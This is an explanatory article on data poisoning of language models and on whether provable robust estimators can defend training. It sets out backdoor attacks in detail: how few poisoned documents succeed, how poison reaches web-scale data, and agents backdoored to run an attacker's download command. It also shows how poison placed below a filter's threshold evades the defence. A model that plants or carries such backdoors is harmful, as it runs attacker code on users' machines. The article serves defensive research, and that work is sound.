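# Can provable robust estimation guarantees defend training against data poisoning?

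## What is data poisoning, and what would a guarantee against it say?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The first known case was a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Large language models have made the problem more pressing because their training text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish.

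Robust statistics, an older field, studies how to estimate a property of a population, such as an average, from a sample in which some entries are wrong, possibly on purpose. Since 2016 it has had fast algorithms that do this for data with many coordinates, with proofs that hold whatever an adversary does with a limited share of the sample. Whether these algorithms meet a model developer's needs depends on what the proofs guarantee about a trained model and on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

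### How a model takes in its data

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. At both stages, the loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits an example. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, usually using the average gradient over a batch of examples. For each input, the network also computes vectors of internal activations, which are called representations of the input.

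Gradients and representations are both points in a space of many dimensions, so robust statistics can be applied to them. The mean of a set of points in d dimensions is the vector of the d coordinate averages. The covariance, written Σ, is a d-by-d table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together. It also determines the variance of the data along any direction v of length one, which is vᵀΣv. Every training step that averages gradients in effect estimates a mean, and a poisoned example enters that average like any other.

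### What attackers want and what they control

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In an early example that NIST describes, researchers made "spam" training examples that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter began to reject legitimate mail. The language-model experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) use gibberish, or French where English should follow, as the poison, and measure the damage by perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) on clean data. Attacks like these do real harm, but NIST notes that a developer who watches standard performance metrics will usually notice them.

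A targeted attack changes the output on specific inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose the maker of a malicious program wants a malware detector to let it through. Adding a few similar files labeled "harmless" to the training set might be enough, and the detector would still catch other malware.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. A backdoor can do more harm when the model can act. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained language models on web text of which at most 0.1% was poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Given a request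 that mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name, the poisoned agents could respond with a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The poisoned models' scores on ordinary benchmarks looked normal, with the largest averaging 58.5% after pretraining and their clean counterpart 58.3%.

NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the test inputs, since somebody has to insert the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the trigger is a file path that the victim's own machine supplies, so the attacker doesn't have to insert it. When the trigger occurs naturally like this, a backdoor differs little from a targeted attack on a whole class of inputs. Researchers score both by the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

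Attackers also differ in what they can control. Some control only the labels, as in label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to genuine examples. Others control the examples but not the labels. NIST considers this "clean-label" setting realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it. The distinction mostly disappears in pretraining, because the text supplies both the input and the token to predict, so whoever writes a page controls both.

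An attacker may also control a contributor, such as a user account on a review site or a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the contractor route as possible but little studied. In federated learning, where many parties train one model together, the contributor could be a participant who sends false updates. Everything from such a source is suspect, so it makes more sense to count bad contributors than bad examples.

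All of this assumes that the developer controls the training procedure. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use a separate term, model poisoning, for attackers who tamper with that procedure and give the victim a finished model. A better way of averaging training data does not defend against model poisoning.

### Contaminated samples

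Robust statistics boils the attacker down to a number and a set of permitted moves. The number is the contamination fraction ε, the share of the data that the adversary controls. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each observation comes with probability 1 − ε from the distribution of interest, X, and with probability ε from a noise distribution N that the adversary picks:

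P = (1 − ε)X + εN

Huber's adversary picks N without seeing the sample, and can only add bad points.

The strong contamination model gives the adversary far more power. As Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, n clean samples are first drawn from the unknown distribution. The adversary inspects all of them, removes up to εn, and replaces them with arbitrary points. The algorithm then receives the n points without being told which are false. ε must be below one half so that clean points remain the majority. The power to delete matters because an adversary who removes the right clean points can shift an average without adding any that look odd.

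Most real poisoners probably fall between the two models. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker sees the clean data and knows the defence but can only add points, because changing stored data would first require breaking into the system. Someone who posts pages on the web knows less. A theorem proved under the strong model covers all of these attackers, since its adversary can do anything they can. The demanding assumption is that the untouched samples come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution.

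Statisticians took more than half a century to get from the problem to usable algorithms. In 1960 John Tukey mixed two bell curves with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other, and asked how much of the wide one it takes before the mean absolute deviation measures spread better than the standard deviation. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) recounts that Tukey's answer was ten times too high and that Huber corrected it to about two observations in a thousand. Huber's 1964 paper started a general theory.

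With one coordinate, the median is an easy replacement for a contaminated mean. With many coordinates, the available estimators were either inaccurate or intractable. The median of each coordinate can be off by about ε standard deviations, and over d coordinates these errors can add up to a distance of about ε√d. At 1% contamination and 10,000 coordinates, that is roughly a full standard deviation. Tukey's extension of the median avoids this growth by considering every direction at once, but it is NP-hard to compute, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. In 1997 Huber still complained that the provably robust methods seemed unable to handle even a 2000-by-50 table.

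Two groups overcame this obstacle in 2016 with algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, obtained errors that do not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, nearly matched this with an error that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the dimension. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, then ran a version on data with hundreds of dimensions.

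These theorems measure the adversary by the fraction of examples it poisons, which is an awkward unit for large models. If k of n examples are poisoned, then ε = k/n, and with k fixed, ε shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues put the same 250 poisoned documents into training sets of very different sizes. The documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, and the backdoor worked in both. An error bound that improves as ε falls would be much smaller for the larger model, by a factor of more than twenty if the bound is proportional to ε. The bound could be correct and the larger model still no safer, if the quantity it limits is not the one the attacker cares about.

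### What a guarantee can promise

The basic theorems of robust statistics bound the error in estimating a parameter, such as a mean. With high probability, the estimate μ̂ lies within some distance of the true mean μ, and that distance depends on ε and on how well-behaved the clean data are. More data will not reduce the distance to zero while the adversary still corrupts the same fraction of the data. These theorems do not refer to a model or to an input that a user might type.

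An average-loss guarantee is an upper limit on a model's expected loss over the clean distribution, L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], that holds for every poison set of the permitted size. Here ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x with correct answer y. Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate limits of this type for simple classifiers whose defence discards training points far from the centre of their class. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with the true centres known, they certified that adding 30% poison could not push the test error above 7%. The true centres are unknown in practice, and when the defence computed them from the poisoned data, the attack raised the error to 40%. Closing that gap partly requires estimating a mean from contaminated data, so a parameter guarantee can be part of an average-loss guarantee. Accurate centres don't always suffice,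 though. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the true centres, because text has many irrelevant features that let poison go undetected.

A pointwise certificate is a proof that the output on a given input x would be the same for every training set that differs from the actual one in at most k examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, prove this for image classifiers, where k counts inserted and deleted examples. The size of k varies from input to input, and *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that every input trivially has a certificate with k = 0, so a certificate is useful only when k is large enough to cover a plausible attack. The unchanged output may also be wrong, so Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, certify that the prediction is correct,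 which is a stronger claim. Work on certificates long focused on classifiers, but *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends them to generated text, including the tool calls of agents.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses an example with two test inputs to show the difference between average and pointwise claims. The attacker has enough poison to make the model misclassify either input, but not both at once. Accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, which is a useful guarantee about the average. But neither prediction is safe, because the attacker can choose which one to flip.

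Targeted attacks and backdoors exploit that freedom. An indiscriminate attack must raise the average loss to succeed, whereas someone planting a backdoor has good reason to leave it unchanged. NIST states that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use today have no information-theoretic security proofs, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to change the training method or accept a narrower claim. Robust statistics can guarantee accurate parameters and, with further argument, low average loss. The question is how much of the harm from poisoning these two guarantees cover, and how much concerns the output on a single input that the attacker has picked.

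## How much poison does it take to corrupt a language model?

Early experiments on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, set it at 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a model that trains on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of text, and the amount would grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage. Their 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens in total, about 600 times fewer.

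### Getting poison into web-scale data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could alter the datasets that developers train on. Some of these datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and change what later downloads contain. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of the some 400 million captioned images it lists.

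Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. The conversion depends on how much of the dataset is Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). At that share, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be roughly 0.004% of the documents.

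Graf and colleagues studied a route that doesn't depend on any particular site: the comment sections of ordinary web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of the pages. In 71.9% of cases the poison survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for junk, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that a poisoned comment on a random page reaches the training set:

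0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

To land 250 poisoned pages, an attacker would have to try about 190,000, which is within reach of automated commenting.

That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy of the page does not reveal. The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, whereas a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of pages, the attacker needs far more than 190,000 attempts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact.

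### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, which brought the number of set-ups to eight. For each set-up, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and they ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

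The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Larger models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the poison's smaller share of the data. The trigger's rarity probably helps too, since almost nothing in clean text contradicts what the model learns about it from the poison. In the runs with half and twice the data, the amount of clean text varied fourfold at a fixed model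 size with little effect on the attack, so increasing model size cannot be the whole explanation.

A second backdoor made the model switch from English to German. For this experiment, the researchers resumed training from published checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

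The number of poisoned examples needed was not quite constant, however. It rose when the researchers packed more poison into each batch. In one test with batches made entirely of poison, the attack success rate became high after four batches, or about 4,000 examples. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, so ten examples in one batch have less effect than ten spread over ten batches. Poison scattered across the web would be spread thinly over many batches, so an attacker would need fewer examples.

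Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples barely changed how much poison the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

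To keep the success rate fixed as n grows, an attacker must keep 0.86^k · ln n constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, so k must rise by ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), which is about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas fit the same points, so this one summarizes their experiments but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

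They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than dataset size. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, so even for one behaviour, there is no universal number of documents that corrupts a model.

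### What survives further training

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive these stages in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues report that, in those tests, the gibberish backdoor survived both stages, but a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

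Clean training weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues had planted, at a speed that depended on how they had inserted the poison. In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over more than 1,700 further training steps. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. Training directly against the planted behaviour worked fastest. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had learned to switch to German, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor.

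That cure works when the developer's training data happen to counteract the behaviour the attacker wants. Safety training does this for backdoors that unlock harmful answers, because it consists largely of harmful requests paired with refusals. It helps much less against a behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

Hu and colleagues tested such a behaviour in the poisoned command-line agents described earlier. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text each, 0.1% of it poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Finally, they gave each model about 1,000 requests that mentioned a triggering file path, sampled 32 responses to each, and counted the attack as successful if any of the 32 contained the attacker's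 command.

By that measure, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The chance that a single response contained the command was 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, respectively. The first measure suits an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, since the attacker needs only one success. The second is closer to the risk of a single encounter. Both rates rose steeply with model size, though results varied a lot between training runs. Across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-response rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

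Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the backdoor usable. Before that stage, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 30.2% on the 32-response measure because it had not yet learned the conversation format. It scored 92.0% afterwards, and the two later stages barely changed that.

Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. Benchmark scores after pretraining matched those of the unpoisoned model. On clean test tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right command name 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent, and reproduced the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. On clean versions of the attack prompts, at most 0.06% of the poisoned models' responses contained the attacker's command.

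The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. The successful documents stated the link between the path and the command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Documents that instead imitated conversations with an agent had a success rate of only 3.2% on the largest model, at the same poisoning rate of 0.1%. Using a rare string as the trigger instead of the file path also cut the success rate of the prose documents from 92.7% to 10.5%. A percentage or count of poisoned documents therefore means little without a description of the attack.

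There is less evidence at lower doses. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if the attack worked in any of 32 responses. With twenty times as much poison, it succeeded on 0.8%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers attributed the higher success rate with less poison to noise. The backdoor existed at 0.0005%, since the same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, but it was very weak.

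Hu and colleagues' attack failed completely with 250 documents, in all five runs across the three model sizes. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the behaviour was harder, it had to survive post-training, and the documents were shorter. Dividing the number of poisoned tokens by the number of documents gives about 200 tokens each, so 250 documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what the gibberish attack used.

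### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Developers also download fine-tuning datasets and finished models, so attackers can bypass the web crawl and its filters. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

Tampering with a checkpoint is a form of model poisoning, and it may involve no poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons gave a capable agent model a hidden malicious behaviour, and that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits in the model's parameters. A developer who fine-tunes such a model on clean data starts with a backdoored model even though the contamination fraction is zero.

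### From counts to contamination fractions

Robust statistics needs the poison as a fraction ε. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each give

ε ≈ (250 × 1,680) / (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

The table applies the same conversion to their smallest model and to the other attacks. The malicious-command results count any success in 32 responses.

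| Attack | Training data | Poison | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600M parameters | 12 billion tokens | 250 documents | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Succeeds |
| Gibberish, 13B parameters | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Succeeds |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples | 5 to 9 × 10⁻² | Above 80% |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples | 5 to 9 × 10⁻⁴ | Above 80% |
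| Malicious command, 4B parameters, file path | 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 10⁻³ | 92.7% |
| Malicious command, 4B parameters, rare string | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 documents | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4% |
| Malicious command, 4B parameters, file path | 100 billion tokens | 250 documents | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0% |

The attacks that clearly worked span more than four orders of magnitude in ε. Even if a developer knew that ε was below one in a hundred thousand, they could not rule out a backdoor. In a small fine-tuning set, an ε of several percent may mean only a few dozen bad examples.

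The poisoned fraction also depends on where the defence operates. Pythia's training batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. At that size, 260 billion tokens would make about 124,000 batches, and 250 poisoned documents could touch at most 250 of them, or about one in 500. In a batch with one such document, poison would be about 0.08% of the tokens. A defence that examines one batch at a time would have to detect that single document among about a thousand sequences.

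The developer could instead filter the data before training. The gibberish attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have left too few for it to work. But the attacker could post more. If the attacker posted 25,000 documents, a filter that caught 99% of them would still miss 250, and all 25,000 would make up only 0.016% of a 260-billion-token corpus. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison. Filters also remove clean text by mistake, and one that wrongly discarded 1% of that corpus would lose 2.6 billion tokens to remove the 420,000 in 250 poisoned documents.

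### Where a constant count may fail

The damage from indiscriminate attacks appears to depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In the pretraining experiments of *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. The paper also proves that if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage for small ε is generally proportional to ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real training departs from this idealized case. Still, such a power law predicts very little average harm at the fractions where the gibberish backdoor worked, and the experiments had to use larger fractions than backdoor studies do.

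For some planted behaviours, the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine success either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments meant to make a model adopt a persona when the name Michael appears. The number of poisoned examples stayed at 600 while the number of clean ones grew. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the persona appeared in at most 8.3% of tests with the name. With 20,000, it appeared in 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, although the poisoned share had fallen below 3%. The clean data had to be of the same kind as the poison; general instruction data did not have this effect. In another fine-tuning study, Phantom Transfer, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poison, not the count. A developer therefore cannot assume that the near-constant count found for certain backdoors will hold for the next one.

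Most of the evidence that a small amount of poison can corrupt a language model comes from behaviours that are easy to specify. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that finding and leaking private data is very different from producing gibberish, and that 250 documents may not be enough to teach it. Hu and colleagues came closer to a realistic attack, but their agents only had to reproduce a fixed string. Their work leaves open whether poison could teach a model to adapt its commands to the machine it is on, or to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

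The smaller runs only weakly test whether the count stays constant for agents. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The success rate rose and then fell as the models and their corpora grew, but with one run per size the differences could be noise.

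Results on model size conflict as well. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With poison at 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced the gap to 2.3 points. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest retained less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models retained the backdoor better. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, model sizes and post-training, so either trend might reverse in a model hundreds of times larger.

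Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they lacked the resources to check. The largest model Souly and colleagues pretrained, at 13 billion parameters, is also far smaller than the leading systems. If 250 of their poisoned documents were still enough in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, ε would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, or one poisoned token in 24 million.

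## What do robust mean and covariance estimators guarantee?

A robust mean estimator limits how far poison can move an average, and a robust covariance estimator does the same for variances and covariances. Both work because poison that shifts an average in some direction also increases the variance in that direction, and a computer can quickly find the direction of largest variance.

### Why simpler methods fail in high dimension

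In a simple example, the clean data come from a standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I) in 10,000 dimensions, so each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 10,000 squared coordinates, which average 1 each, so nearly every point lies within a few units of distance √10,000 = 100 from the centre. An attacker controls 1% of the data and puts all of it at distance 100 in a single direction u.

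The attack moves the plain mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, whereas without it the average of a million points would be within about 0.1 of the truth. Pruning points that are unusually far from the rest doesn't help here, because the poison is as far from the centre as the clean data are. Pruning only prevents attacks that place points much farther away, where even a single point could move the mean without limit. In d dimensions, an attacker who stays at distance √d can always move the mean by about ε√d.

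Medians do no better. Suppose u is the diagonal direction, so that every coordinate of a poisoned point equals 1, an ordinary value. The poison still puts an extra 1% of the data above the centre in every coordinate, which shifts each coordinate's median by about 0.013. Over 10,000 coordinates, these shifts combine to move the estimate a distance of about 1.3, more than the plain mean moves. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. It stops a remote point from pulling harder than a near one, but all the points in this example are about equally far away, so it also moves by about 1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median's error can also grow like ε√d, even with unlimited data.

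The Tukey median avoids this growth. When the data is projected onto any line, the ordinary median of the projections is within about ε of the true centre's projection. A point that agrees with the median along every line is therefore within about ε of the true mean, whatever the dimension. However, there are too many lines to check. One algorithm that Diakonikolas and Kane describe checks a grid of directions whose number grows exponentially with d, and when d is 10,000, 2^d has more than 3,000 digits. The algorithms of 2016 come close to the same accuracy without searching the grid, because they only need the direction in which the poison does the most damage.

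### The filter

Suppose poison makes up a fraction ε of the data and moves the mean by Δ along some direction v. The poisoned points must then lie, on average, Δ/ε from the true mean along v. Their average squared distance is at least (Δ/ε)², so they add roughly

ε · (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

or more to the variance along v. In the example Δ is 1 and ε is 0.01, which gives about 100. The exact figure is 0.99 from the clean points plus 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 from the gap between the two groups, or 99.99 in all. Clean data would have a variance of 1.

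The direction of largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue. Standard numerical methods find both without trying directions one by one. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector and its eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is close to what clean data would give, stop and output the mean.
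4. Otherwise, project every point onto the eigenvector, remove the most extreme points, and return to step 1.

In the example, the poison lies 99 units from the contaminated mean along u. Even among a million clean points, hardly any would lie more than 6 units away, so one pass can remove all the poison without removing any clean data.

A more careful attacker places the poison where it overlaps with clean points, so step 4 needs a rule for what counts as extreme. For Gaussian data, the filter compares the share of points beyond each possible cutoff with the share expected under a bell curve. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the variance is inflated enough, there is a cutoff with several times more points beyond it than expected, and at least two-thirds of those points are poison. Deleting all of them removes some clean points too, but poison makes up a smaller share of the remaining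 data.

If the developer knows only an upper bound on the variance, the filter can't compare the data with a bell curve. It can instead delete extreme points at random, each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean along the eigenvector. On average, each pass removes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones. With probability at least two-thirds, the total loss of clean points stays below a small multiple of ε. Other versions reduce the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them.

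No version has to find all the poisoned points. If the attacker scattered the same 1% at distance 100 in random directions, they could be impossible to tell from clean data, but they would mostly cancel out. In a dataset of a million points, they would move the mean by about 0.01.

The clean points must be well-behaved too, since the attacker may delete some of them and the filter will delete more. Stability makes this requirement precise. Scale the data so that the clean variance is 1 in every direction. A clean sample S with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every direction v of length one and every subset S′ that keeps at least a 1 − ε share of S,

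|average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ

|average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

This means that deleting an ε fraction of the sample cannot change its mean or variance much along any direction. For a large Gaussian sample and ε = 1%, deleting the highest 1% of values along a line moves the mean by about 0.027 standard deviations. Deleting the 1% of values farthest from the mean lowers the variance by about 7.5%. A δ of about 0.03 therefore satisfies both conditions.

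Stability is what justifies stopping in step 3. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if an attacker has corrupted an ε fraction of a stable sample and the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, then the mean μ̂ of the corrupted sample satisfies

‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ O(δ + √(ελ))

where O(·) hides a constant factor that doesn't depend on the dimension. The term √(ελ) is the variance calculation run backwards, since poison that adds only λ to the variance can move the mean by at most about √(ελ). The δ allows for what the attacker can do by deleting clean points. The bound holds even against an attacker who knows the algorithm.

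Such an attacker can still keep the variance just below the filter's stopping threshold. Anderson and Phillips (2025) report in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that the code released with the 2017 paper stops once the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is about 1.14 at 1% contamination. Poison placed 3.8 units out along one direction would raise the variance there to about 1.13, so the filter would not remove it. The mean would move by only 0.038 instead of 1, but the attacker would still choose the direction.

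### Error rates and sample sizes

How small δ can be depends on the clean distribution's tails, meaning how often clean points lie far from the mean. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall off at least as fast as a bell curve's in every direction. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, proves the following bounds for filters under the strong contamination model, each holding with probability at least 9/10.

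| Clean data | Estimate | Error | Samples, up to log factors | With ε = 1% and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | Mean | O(σ√ε) | d/ε | 0.1σ from 10⁶ samples |
| Sub-Gaussian with covariance I | Mean | O(ε√log(1/ε)) | d/ε² | 0.02 from 10⁸ samples |
| Gaussian with mean zero | Covariance | O(ε log(1/ε)) | d²/ε² | 0.05 from 10¹² samples |

The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only the rough scale of the error. The bound for covariance I also applies to any other covariance the developer knows, because the developer can whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean part has covariance I (equal variance in every direction). The error is O(ε^(1−1/k)) in the case between the table's extremes where the covariance is known and the clean data have bounded k-th moments (averages of the k-th power of the distance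 from the mean along a line).

The covariance bound uses a relative measure of error. It whitens with the true covariance Σ, compares the estimate Σ̂ with the identity, and takes the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries:

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F

A direction in which the data barely vary thus counts as much as one in which they vary widely.

The algorithm estimates a covariance by estimating a mean. If X has mean zero, its covariance is the average of the matrix XXᵀ, so the algorithm treats each XXᵀ as a vector with d² entries and robustly estimates the mean of those vectors. If the mean isn't zero, subtracting the points in pairs cancels it but doubles the contamination fraction. The filter also requires a bound on how much XXᵀ varies in clean data, which depends on the unknown covariance. For Gaussian data, twice the sample covariance is an upper bound on the true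 one, because poison can raise the sample covariance a lot but can't lower it much. This bound yields a first estimate, the estimate yields a tighter bound, and a few rounds bring the error down to O(ε log(1/ε)).

Robust estimators still have ordinary sampling error. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, separate it from the error that poison causes. For clean data with bounded p-th moments, and leaving out a term for the chance of failure, the best achievable error is of order

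√(tr(Σ)/n) + ν_p · ε^(1−1/p)

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, and ν_p measures the size of the p-th moments in the worst direction. Adding data shrinks only the first term. The formula depends on the dimension only through tr(Σ), so data that vary mainly in a few directions need far fewer samples than the table suggests.

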